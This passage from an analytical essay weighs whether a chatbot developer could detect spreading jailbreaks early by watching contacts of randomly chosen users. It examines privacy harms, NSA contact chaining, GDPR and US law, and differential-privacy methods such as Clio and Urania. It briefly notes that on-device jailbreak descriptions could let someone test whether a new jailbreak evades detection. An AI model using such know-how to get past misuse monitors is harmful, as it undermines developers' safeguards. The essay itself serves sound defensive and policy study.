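Sensors have done nothing wrong, but that alone doesn't justify the objection, because random sampling also picks innocent people and many travellers accept random searches at airports. Airports, however, don't search someone more often because many other passengers have that person's phone number. If contact sampling is worse than random sampling, the reason must be where the developer got its information about who knows whom, or who receives the extra scrutiny.

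### Volunteers and the people they know

The objection does not apply to a panel of volunteers like the one in the flu study. Christakis and Fowler obtained written consent from all 744 participants, and a Harvard ethics committee approved the study. A student named by a friend received an invitation and could decline it. They also proposed larger versions. A university could recruit named friends who agree to let it track their visits to the health service, and a city could recruit about a thousand people who agree to report symptoms by text message.

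Even so, not everyone in the data had consented. Participants named people who never joined the study, so the researchers' map of friendships included 1,789 identifiable students, more than half of whom (1,045) had not enrolled. The intrusion was slight, since the researchers presumably knew little about most of the students who had not enrolled beyond who had named them.

In the same paper, Christakis and Fowler wrote that Google or another search engine could follow the online behaviour of a friend group, or of central people identified from email records. This suggestion is much closer to the chatbot proposal, and they did not mention asking those people for permission.

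A volunteer panel would work less well for jailbreaks than for flu. A person who plans to misuse a chatbot can decline to join, or join and use a second account, whereas joining a panel doesn't affect whether someone catches flu. Volunteers could instead report jailbreaks that other people send them, but the senders would not have agreed to be reported, and some would be the volunteers' friends.

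Unlike a volunteer, Sam has never shared his contacts with the developer, but his landlord has shared a list that includes the number on Sam's account. If the developer follows that tie, it will study Sam's conversations because of his landlord's choice, and Sam can't prevent this by keeping his own contacts private. The developer could protect him by using only ties that both people have disclosed. But if one user in ten uploads contacts, independently of their friends, only 1 per cent of ties will be disclosed by both people, compared with 19 per cent by at least one.

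People without accounts have even less control. OpenAI tells them that their ability to exercise their privacy rights "may be limited" because importing takes only seconds, although the company may keep their coded phone numbers afterwards. They can't become sensors, but the stored codes could still reveal that two users know the same person.

### An unrelated offence

Suppose an analyst looking for jailbreaks reads that a user has been hiding income from the tax office. Under random sampling, tax evaders who use the chatbot equally often are equally likely to be discovered this way. Contact sampling makes discovery more likely for evaders whom more people know, which is an arbitrary way to decide who gets caught.

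Such discoveries would not be rare. In the earlier example, about 97 per cent of the flags raised among sensors were false, so analysts would spend most of their time on conversations unrelated to the technique. OpenAI's European privacy policy lets the company share personal data with authorities or other third parties if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken the law or its terms.

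A developer could promise to use sensors' conversations only to find and block techniques, except where someone's life is in danger. That would remove much of the harm, but it would not protect the tax evader from a court order. Studying a conversation closely could also create a labelled record that a court would find easier to request than the original.

### People whose work is knowing people

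Journalists and political organisers have many contacts because of what they do. Suppose the developer with 100 million users draws a new control group of 10,000 every week, and users have ten visible contacts on average. If the number of contacts a user has is unrelated to the number their contacts have, a user with ten contacts has about a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming a sensor within a year, while a journalist with 500 has a 23 per cent chance. Under random sampling, both would have a 0.5 per cent chance.

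The journalist is even more likely to be picked if her sources have few other visible ties. When she is a source's only visible contact, perhaps because the source has cautiously hidden every other tie, drawing that source always leads to her. If this were true of all 500 sources, her chance of being picked over the year would be about 93 per cent.

She may have typed notes from confidential interviews into the chatbot, so monitoring her could also affect her sources. A developer could exempt journalists and organisers, but it would then need a list of them, and holding a list of political organisers is itself dangerous. Capping everyone's chance of selection would avoid the need for a list, but the sensors would then give less advance warning of a spreading jailbreak.

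### Watching a few instead of everyone

Defenders of the proposal have a good argument if sampling means watching 10,000 people instead of 100 million, since that intrudes less. But the developer may already be monitoring everyone. OpenAI's policy provides for "monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms", and Anthropic's classifiers screen all traffic to some of its models. In that case, sampling spares nobody from scrutiny, and the developer studies the sensors closely in addition to scanning everyone.

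The reply is stronger when contact sampling is compared with a larger random sample. In the earlier example, 50,000 sensors performed as well as 150,000 controls, so contact sampling would subject a third as many people to close study, though perhaps not many fewer conversations. People can reasonably disagree about whether that is an improvement, because using sensors affects fewer people but using controls spreads the burden equally.

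Contact sampling does not involve accusing anyone. The developer starts from a random user, and a sensor need not be connected to anyone under suspicion, whereas backward tracing starts from people who have used a jailbreak. But a person can object to a stranger reading their medical questions even if the stranger suspects them of nothing.

The most serious reply is that a jailbreak might help someone build a biological weapon. Preventing that could justify intruding considerably on the privacy of a few thousand people. But the justification depends on how much the sensors add, and they would give the first warning of only a narrow set of techniques. For now, the risk of such harm is a better argument for a trial on a small random sample, which doesn't require anyone's contacts, than for a sensor group.

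### Contact chaining by intelligence agencies

The best-documented case of a large organisation studying people because of whom they know is the US National Security Agency's (NSA's) use of telephone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US government watchdog, describes it in detail in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted Under Section 215* (2014). The NSA collected records of who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Its analysts then started from one number and followed its calls outward, a method called *contact chaining*.

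1. An analyst proposed a starting number, and one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism.
2. The search returned every number in contact with the starting number, then the contacts of those numbers, and then one further step.
3. Every number within three steps could go into a separate database, which analysts could search without showing any suspicion about the person they were searching for.

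If each person had 75 new contacts, one search would reach 5,625 people at the second step and over 420,000 at the third. PCLOB estimated that about 300 starting numbers a year would bring in the records of more than 120 million telephone numbers. PCLOB also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In 2020 a federal appeals court ruled that the programme had broken the surveillance law it operated under and suggested that it might also have been unconstitutional.

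Contact sampling is milder than the agency's programme in that it takes one step, picks one person, and doesn't treat that person as linked to a suspect. But it is harsher in that the developer would study what people wrote, while the programme covered only the fact that they had been in touch. The agency's technicians could also remove "high volume" numbers before analysis as unwanted data, whereas contact sampling is meant to find highly connected people.

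Tracing from confirmed users of a jailbreak would resemble contact chaining much more closely. Suppose ten confirmed users have 30 contacts each, and everyone further out has 29 new ones. One step would reach 300 people, a second would reach 8,700 and a third about 252,000. A second step can be justified. PCLOB's later review of the programme's successor gave the example of two known members of a network who communicate only through someone investigators have not identified. One step from either member shows contact with an unknown person, and a second reveals that this person connects them. A developer might have a similar reason, but because each step reaches so many more people, it should probably set the limit on steps before it starts.

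### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses most of these concerns. It would make contact sampling hard to justify without consent, though it does not ban the method outright.

Article 5 requires a company to collect personal data for specified purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. Under Article 6, compatibility depends partly on how closely the purposes are related, the context in which the company collected the data, and how the new use could affect the person. Finding friends is not closely related to deciding whose conversations to study, and people who upload an address book would hardly expect it to be used for that. Under OpenAI's current policy, choosing sensors would be a new purpose for uploaded contacts. The company could more easily defend using its records of whom people interact with.

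The developer also needs a legal basis. When the law doesn't require it to act, OpenAI relies on "legitimate interests" to prevent misuse. Preventing dangerous misuse is clearly a legitimate interest, but Article 6 also requires that the processing be necessary and that people's interests and rights not outweigh the developer's interest. In a 2023 judgment on Meta's use of personal data, the EU's Court of Justice held that processing on this basis must be strictly necessary, which depends on whether less intrusive methods would work as well.

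A regulator could reasonably conclude that contact sampling fails this test, since a larger random sample would find as many cases without any contact data. The developer could answer that the larger sample would expose three times as many people to close study. The GDPR doesn't settle which method is less intrusive. Article 5's data minimisation rule, which limits personal data to what a purpose requires, leads to the same dispute.

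Under Article 21, users can object to processing that relies on legitimate interests, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds that override their interests. A company would struggle to show such grounds for a sensor who has done nothing. But people can object only if they know about the programme. Article 14 generally requires a company to inform people whose data it obtained from someone else, including Sam, whose number came from his landlord. A developer would probably try to use the exceptions to this rule, such as the one for cases where informing people would seriously impair the purpose of the processing.

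Replacing phone numbers with codes doesn't necessarily exempt them from data protection law. In a 2021 case against WhatsApp, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, decided that the coded numbers of people without accounts were personal data because of how WhatsApp stored them alongside its users' details. WhatsApp challenged the decision in court.

Finally, Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. Under the regulators' guidelines, any two of nine warning signs are usually enough to require an assessment. A sensor programme would show at least three, since it monitors people systematically, works on a large scale and combines datasets that the company collected for different purposes. The assessment would have to explain why the programme needs contacts at all, and would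 be a good place to report the results of a trial without them.

### Messages between users

Stricter rules apply when people use a service to communicate with each other. Article 5(1) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of communications and of the related traffic data, such as who messaged whom and when. With some exceptions, nobody else may intercept or monitor either without the consent of the users concerned. Article 6(1) requires providers to erase or anonymise traffic data once they no longer need it to transmit the message. A developer's user graph built from private messages would consist of this kind of data.

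The EU takes these rules seriously enough that messaging companies needed an exception to scan for child sexual abuse material. Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted its position at first reading to extend Regulation 2021/1232* describes it as an exception from Articles 5(1) and 6(1). It lapsed on 3 April 2026. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* reports that this left a gap in the legal basis for voluntary scanning until the Council approved a replacement on 23 July. The new exception runs until 2028 and does not cover end-to-end encrypted apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

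The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) limits the exception to combating online child sexual abuse, so a developer couldn't use it to look for jailbreaks. If the directive covers private messages between a chatbot's users, monitoring them for jailbreaks would need consent or some other exception.

Ordinary conversations with a chatbot probably don't fall under these rules. Digital Watch's *EU interim ePrivacy derogation for voluntary CSAM detection expires* explains that the exception covered services such as messaging, webmail and internet telephony. EU law defines such services by the exchange of information between people. Group chats and direct messages are more likely to count, although the law leaves out services in which messaging is only a minor feature of another service. The ties most likely to carry a jailbreak may therefore have the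 strongest legal protection. OpenAI treats messages between its users as content, so its policy provides for monitoring them.

### Limits on orders to monitor, and duties to reduce risk

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) forbids authorities to require general monitoring by intermediary services, which are companies that transmit or store other people's information. The commentary *Art 8 DSA No general monitoring or active fact-finding obligations* (2025) quotes the provision, which also rules out a general duty to look actively for signs of illegal activity. The provision limits what governments can demand but does not stop a developer from monitoring users on its own initiative.

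It isn't clear how far the Digital Services Act applies to chatbots. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category with extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The Commission called it a "hybrid service" that can respond to prompts by searching the web, among other ways (Euronews, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*, 2026).

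Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function in the EU are only some of its users there, and that not every conversation involves a search. They compare ChatGPT's designation to that of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messaging. They also see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but consider the question open.

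By January 2027 OpenAI must begin assessing and reducing the risks that its designated service poses. The European Commission says these include illegal content and risks to public security and fundamental rights, including privacy. If the duty covers the chat function, OpenAI could cite it to justify a sensor group, but would also have to count the group as a privacy risk.

The EU's AI Act gives providers a clearer reason to monitor. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models' security. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that fail to comply. A provider that ignored jailbreaks circulating among its users would struggle to show that it had met these duties. But the Act doesn't prescribe contact sampling, and Article 2 leaves the GDPR and the ePrivacy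 Directive in force, so the duty to reduce risk doesn't excuse an unlawful way of choosing sensors.

### The main US rules

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and it applies to a private company only when the company acts as the government's agent. It would probably not apply to a developer that set up a sensor group on its own initiative, but it might if the developer did so at an agency's request.

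The federal Wiretap Act generally prohibits intercepting communications, but it makes exceptions where one party consents and where a provider needs to protect its rights or property. A developer could argue that it is a party to conversations with its own chatbot, but it couldn't use that argument for messages between users. The Act also forbids telephone companies to monitor calls at random except for quality checks, a limit that covers voice calls but not typed messages. Some states are stricter. California, for example, requires everyone in a confidential communication to consent to its recording.

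The Stored Communications Act lets providers look at messages stored on their own systems but restricts what they can disclose to others. One exception allows a provider to give police messages that it "inadvertently obtained" and that appear to concern a crime. If an analyst deliberately opened a sensor's conversation to look for a jailbreak and found tax evasion, lawyers could argue over whether the discovery was inadvertent. It is also unclear whether the Act covers chatbot conversations.

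US consumer law comes closest to the GDPR's rule on purposes. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, can act against companies that mislead people about their data. In 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million after the government alleged that it had asked for phone numbers to secure accounts and then used them to target advertising. A developer that asked for contacts to help people find friends, and then secretly used them to choose whom to monitor, would invite a similar complaint. California's privacy law also requires companies to use personal data only in ways that are reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which they collected it, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context.

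Disclosing the programme would therefore help a developer in both the United States and the EU. It would also give people who trade jailbreaks a reason to hide their connections from the developer, and the sensor group would then increasingly consist of people who do not trade them.

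## Privacy guarantees and what they cost in warning time

Technical methods can limit what other people learn from a monitoring programme, such as who knows a particular journalist. Differential privacy, the strongest of these, would probably delay an alarm by more time than contact sampling saves. None of these methods addresses Sam's complaint that the developer is studying his conversations because of his landlord's contact list.

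### Removing names

The simplest protection is to replace every name in the user graph with a random number before analysts, contractors or researchers see it. This doesn't work well, because the pattern of links can identify people.

An attacker who expects a network to be released can open a few accounts and link them to one another in a random pattern and to the people they want to identify. After the release, the attacker searches for the pattern and follows its links to the targets. Backstrom, Dwork and Kleinberg (2007), in *Wherefore Art Thou R3579X*, tried this on a copy of the blogging site LiveJournal with 4.4 million accounts. Seven planted accounts were enough to identify about 70 people and learn which of the roughly 2,400 pairs among them were linked. On a chatbot that accepts address books, an attacker might create these links by uploading the targets' phone numbers.

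Ordinary users can do something similar without preparing for it. In the same network, groups of three or four friends could often locate themselves by their own links and then recognise a few of their neighbours. The developer would have no suspicious behaviour to detect.

Another approach matches the anonymous network against a second one that still has names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2009), in *De-anonymizing Social Networks*, matched an anonymous copy of part of Twitter against the photo-sharing site Flickr. They started with 150 people whose accounts they had already paired, and their algorithm then repeatedly paired accounts whose neighbours were already paired. Among people known to use both sites, it identified 30.8 per cent correctly and 12.1 per cent wrongly, and left the rest unmatched. These percentages give more weight to people with more links, whom contact sampling also tends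 to select.

The developer itself already knows which account belongs to whom. Removing names could therefore protect users only from other people who obtained the graph.

### A guarantee about any one person

Backstrom and colleagues concluded that protecting people in network data requires a precise definition of a breach, and discussed differential privacy as one that gives very strong guarantees. It applies to procedures that take in data and publish a partly random result. Kasiviswanathan, Nissim and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing Graphs with Node Differential Privacy*, state the condition for networks. For any two networks G and G′ that differ by one protected item, and any set S of possible results, a procedure A must satisfy:

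Pr[A(G) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(G′) is in S] + δ

Here ε (epsilon) limits how much the protected item can affect the probabilities, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure, often zero. If the protected item is one person's data and δ is zero, an ε of 0.1 means that person's data can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely. An ε of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and an ε of 10 allows a factor of 22,000, which guarantees very little.

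The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise from the Laplace distribution, whose height peaks sharply at zero and falls by a factor of e for every step of a fixed size, called the scale, away from zero. If one person can change the count by at most 1, noise of scale 1/ε is enough, because moving the count by 1 then changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most e^ε. If one person can change the count by as much as 500, the scale has to be 500 times as large.

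The strength of a privacy guarantee depends heavily on what it protects. *Link protection* hides whether any one tie exists. *Person protection* hides whether someone is in the network, along with all their ties. Under link protection, a published figure would reveal very little about whether Sam's landlord has Sam's number, but it could reveal that somebody has 500 contacts.

Link protection is also weakest for the people with the most links. Hiding all 500 of the journalist's links means applying the permitted factor 500 times, so an ε of 0.1 per link becomes an ε of 50 for her. She needs person protection, which is much harder to combine with contact sampling.

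### Hubs and caps

One hub can determine much of a sensor group. In the five-person network, removing Ana leaves her four friends with no contacts, so the sensor group disappears. If 500 controls in a larger network picked the same hub, they would have picked other people without that hub, so the number of sensors who had used a technique could change by up to 500. Counting the hub only once doesn't solve this, because removing the hub could still bring in 500 new sensors.

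With 10,000 controls among 100 million users, even someone with thousands of contacts would seldom be picked twice. But the guarantee must hold for every possible network, however unusual, unless the developer can show that the bad cases are rare enough to fit within δ.

Kasiviswanathan and colleagues address this by capping the number of links per person. If nobody has more than 20 contacts, removing one person can change the picks of at most 20 others, so much less noise is needed. However, simply deleting everyone above the cap isn't safe. Suppose a thousand people have 21 contacts each, including one person they all share. Removing that person leaves each of them with 20 contacts, so all thousand reappear in the data.

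Kasiviswanathan and colleagues deal with this by adding extra noise that depends on how many people are close to the cap or, for some statistics, by replacing deletion with a calculation that changes more gradually. To count links, for example, they treat the network as a system of pipes in which each person can carry a limited flow. Adding or removing one person then changes the maximum flow by at most twice the cap.

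Capping contact counts reduces early warning because it makes the users with the most contacts less likely to be picked as sensors. Suppose one user in nine has 50 contacts and everyone else has five, which gives the average of 10 contacts and the exposure ratio of 3 in the earlier example. If the developer picks sensors in proportion to their number of contacts, but counts at most 20 for anyone, the exposure ratio falls to 2 and the lead falls from 1.6 doublings to one. With a cap of five, everyone is equally likely to be picked and there is no lead.

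### Counting techniques with noise

The noise added for differential privacy would delay alarms even if the developer ignored contacts. Early warning means noticing a technique while very few people use it, and differential privacy limits how much so few people's behaviour can affect a published result.

Suppose a developer publishes daily user counts for 1,000 techniques it can already recognise. It counts each user once, under one technique, so removing a user changes one count by 1. It adds Laplace noise of scale 1 to every count, which gives an ε of 1, and raises an alarm when a noisy count exceeds a threshold t.

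1. If nobody is using a technique, noise alone pushes its count above t with probability ½ × e^−t.
2. If all 1,000 techniques are out of use, the developer should expect 500 × e^−t false alarms a day.
3. To keep this to 0.1 a day, t has to be about 8.5.
4. A technique therefore needs about nine users before an alarm is likely, whereas an exact count could reveal the first.
5. Growing from one user to nine takes log₂(9), or about 3.2, doublings.

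This delay is twice the 1.6 doublings that the developer would gain by sampling contacts.

The delay is the same whether the developer counts controls, sensors or everyone, but it matters less when the method finds cases early. The table uses the earlier example of a technique that starts with one person among 100 million and whose number of users doubles every two days. It assumes that the developer counts each sensor once and hides only what that person typed, so noise of scale 1 is enough.

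| Whom the developer counts | Day on which it should expect its first case | Day on which it should expect nine cases |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 controls | 22 | 28 |
| 50,000 sensors | 19 | 25 |
| Everyone, using a detector that recognises 1 per cent of the technique's users | 13 | 20 |

Noisy counts from a very poor detector run on everyone would raise an alarm only about a day later than exact counts from the sensors, and would not use anyone's contacts.

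The developer could shorten the delay slightly by accepting more false alarms. Allowing one a day instead of 0.1 lowers the threshold to 6.2 and shortens the delay by about half a doubling. Strengthening the privacy guarantee has a larger effect, since halving ε doubles the threshold and lengthens the delay by a whole doubling.

The example so far covers only one day. If the same person can appear in the counts every day, the values of ε add up, reaching 30 after 30 days. To keep the monthly total at 1, the developer would need noise of scale 30 and a threshold of about 256 users, a delay of eight doublings. It could avoid this delay by counting each user only on the first day of the month they used any technique, but it would then miss regular jailbreakers who switched to a new technique later in the month. Other methods would also shorten the delay, because they use up the privacy allowance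 mainly when an alarm goes off.

The example also assumes a list of known techniques, but early warning is most valuable for a technique that isn't on any list. If the developer added a new row whenever someone tried an unfamiliar technique, the row would reveal that someone had tried it. *Partition selection* avoids this by publishing an item only if enough people share it. Suppose the developer wants at most a one-in-a-billion chance that a technique with a single user appears. With noise of scale 1, the threshold has to be about 21 users, which delays the warning by 4.4 doublings in the number of users. The software would also have to recognise that 21 differently worded conversations used the same technique.

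Protecting the sensors' links as well would delay the warning much more. With contacts capped at 20, removing one person could change 20 sensors, so the noise would need a scale of at least 20 and the threshold would be about 170 cases. If the developer instead hides only what sensors typed, as in the table, the counts might reveal something about who knows whom.

### Searching for a targeted group

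The noise can do less damage if the developer protects only innocent people. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) divides a population into a targeted group, such as terrorists or people with a disease, and a protected group containing everyone else. An agency knows who is linked to whom, but it has to investigate a person to learn their group, and it can't investigate everyone. The guarantee hides the links of protected people.

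Acting on targets can expose those links. Pacific Standard's *Searching Private Data, and Ensuring It Stays Private* gives the example of someone with a rare, stigmatised disease who has talked to a small-town doctor and to an uncle specialising in the disease. If police arrest both for fraud related to the disease, neighbours may wonder what connected the two and guess that the patient has it.

Kearns and colleagues' search tries to prevent such inferences:

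1. Start with a known target and investigate that person's contacts. Do the same for every new target found, until all the remaining contacts turn out to be protected.
2. Score everyone not yet investigated by how many of their contacts are also contacts of known targets.
3. Add Laplace noise of scale 20 to each score, and investigate people in order of their noisy scores.
4. On finding a new target, return to step 1.

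The first step needs no noise because the search publishes only a list of targets, which never includes the protected people it investigates. The privacy loss, ε, depends on how many separate groups of linked targets the search finds, not on how many people it investigates. For k groups, ε is (k − 1) ÷ 20. After four groups, any one protected person's links can make an outcome at most about 16 per cent more likely.

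Kearns and colleagues tested the search on two networks, one of 235,710 film actors and one of 956,043 scientific authors. They had no real targeted groups, so they simulated them by letting membership spread through each network. When most targets belonged to one large group, the noisy search found them almost as quickly as an exact one. It lagged further behind when there were several sizeable groups. Both searches found few targets when all the groups were small. In every test on the actor network, the factor e^ε stayed below 2.

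This is encouraging for a developer that wants to trace a jailbreak from confirmed users, who may well form linked groups. It is less relevant to contact sampling, which starts without known cases. The simulated targets had also spread along the recorded links, so the agency's network data was better than a developer's is likely to be.

The guarantee also doesn't cover being investigated, which many users would object to most. Kearns and colleagues assume that investigations are secret and always give the right answer. They distinguish "informational privacy", which concerns what others can deduce from the published list, from the "intrusion" of the investigation itself. More noise gives protected people more informational privacy but makes the search less efficient, so the agency has to investigate more people. For Ana, more noise would lower the risk that outsiders learn whom she knows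 but raise the risk that someone reads her conversations.

In *Privacy for the Protected (Only)*, an earlier version of the paper, Kearns, Roth and colleagues (2015) point out that investigating everyone would protect links perfectly, because the search would not use them. They set this option aside because it could cost too much and because subjecting a whole population to background checks may be indefensible. Cost is much less of an obstacle for a chatbot developer with an automated detector. The moral objection still applies, though an automated check is less intrusive than a background investigation.

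### Summaries instead of conversations

A developer can also reduce how many conversations its staff read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic does this. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A model then describes each remaining group, and a final check removes any description that contains private information. An audit using 5,000 conversations found no private information in the final descriptions.

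Clio has already helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines. The coordination would have been hard to see in any single conversation. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so 100 million would cost about $49,000 at the same rate.

The minimum group size, however, delays warning much as a noise threshold does. With a hypothetical minimum of 50 accounts, the number of accounts using a technique would have to double about 5.6 times, starting from one, before the technique could appear. Grouping conversations by topic would also split a jailbreak across groups if its users wanted different things. The developer could avoid this by asking the model to describe how people phrased their requests.

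Clio's privacy depends partly on language models following instructions, and Tamkin and colleagues say that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to descriptions as detailed as Clio's. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from AI-generated summaries, explains that differential privacy would prevent attackers from reliably extracting individual records.

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, built a system similar to Clio but with a formal privacy guarantee. It groups conversations with a differentially private algorithm, adds noise to the group sizes and skips groups whose noisy size is too small. A language model then reads a sample of conversations from each remaining group and picks up to five keywords per conversation from a fixed list. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes each group's summary from the most common keywords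 without seeing any conversations.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on public chatbot conversations, private summaries made with the weakest guarantee they tried covered 72 per cent of the topics found by a version without formal privacy. With the strongest, the summaries covered 8 per cent, and the number of groups fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the strongest guarantee was fairly loose, because its components add up to an ε of 5, which allows the probability of a given output to change by a factor of nearly 150.

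Language models comparing the two kinds of summary preferred the private one 62 to 70 per cent of the time. The private summaries can therefore be good descriptions of the groups that are kept, but a new jailbreak would probably be in a group that is dropped. Liu and colleagues suspect that their grouping algorithm systematically excludes some kinds of conversation, but they could not tell from their tests which kinds.

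Urania has other limits as a warning system. Its list of about 200 keywords is unlikely to describe an unfamiliar technique. Its privacy guarantee covers single conversations, so it is weaker for someone who uses a jailbreak in 20 of them. Urania also analyses a fixed batch of conversations, and Liu and colleagues leave open how to update the results as new ones arrive.

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google researchers used Urania to study how people create and edit images. *SHIP* (2026) considers five methods with strict privacy guarantees, including Urania, and adapts Urania to organise its findings in a hierarchy. Better algorithms may find more topics at the same ε, but their results still can't depend heavily on one person without breaking the guarantee.

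### From an alarm to a fix

A developer might learn from a noisy count that about 40 people are using an unfamiliar technique to ask about poisons. To block the technique, the developer also needs to know what those people typed. A differentially private result can't include the text of one person's conversation, because it would then depend almost entirely on that person.

Someone, or another language model, therefore has to open individual conversations. Tamkin and colleagues expect Anthropic's safety team to investigate worrying groups further. Any guarantee about the published summaries does not cover what that team learns from a particular conversation. Training a classifier with differential privacy would not solve the problem either, because Anthropic's quick fixes work by learning a lot from one reported example, and the guarantee limits how much a classifier can learn from any one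 person.

The developer can at least limit what it reads by waiting for an alarm, opening only conversations in the flagged group, and having a model separate the jailbreak from the request, as the active monitoring in *JailbreaksOverTime* did. The request might reveal an illness or a crime, while a jailbreak copied from a friend usually reveals little about the person who pasted it. Partition selection could even release a passage if more than about 21 people had typed it identically, but this would not work for a jailbreak that everyone had reworded.

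#### Volunteers

Volunteers could agree to let the developer read their conversations, which would give it the text without added noise. The warning would come later, however, because people who plan misuse will tend not to volunteer. If 10,000 volunteers are half as likely as other users to have a technique, the developer should expect its first case when about 20,000 people have it, compared with 10,000 for a random sample of the same size.

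Recruiting contacts would help, as it did in the flu study. If the developer instead invited randomly chosen contacts until 10,000 had agreed, and being better connected tripled their chance of having the technique, the figure would fall to about 6,700. That is twice the 3,300 for sensors who have no choice, but still better than a random sample. The estimate depends heavily on the made-up assumption that volunteers are half as likely to have the technique. If they were only a tenth as likely, the panel would be of little use.

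#### Keeping data on the phone

An app on each control member's phone could pick the random contact itself and send the developer only the chosen account. The developer would never hold a user graph, and the rest of the contact list would stay private. But if the app on Sam's landlord's phone picked Sam, the developer would still study Sam's conversations.

The phone could also compare what its owner types with coded descriptions of known jailbreaks and report only whether it found a match. This would add little privacy in an ordinary chatbot, because the developer receives the conversation anyway. It would matter more for services such as WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, where Meta can't read what people ask its AI.

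Each phone could randomise its own answer, which would protect users from the developer as well as from outsiders but make the total far less accurate. Suppose 100 million phones each send the true answer about a technique 73 per cent of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, which gives an ε of 1 for that answer. The randomisation alone would typically move the estimated total by about 9,600 users. With the earlier limit of 0.1 false alarms a day across 1,000 techniques, a technique would need about 36,000 users to trigger an alarm, instead of nine.

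Liu and colleagues suggest combining differential privacy with methods such as secure multi-party computation, which can add up private answers without revealing them. The system could then add noise just once, to the total, and the threshold could return to about nine users. But on-device matching would still find only known techniques, and every phone would need a copy of their descriptions. Someone writing a new jailbreak could use that copy to test whether the system would recognise it, without contacting the developer.
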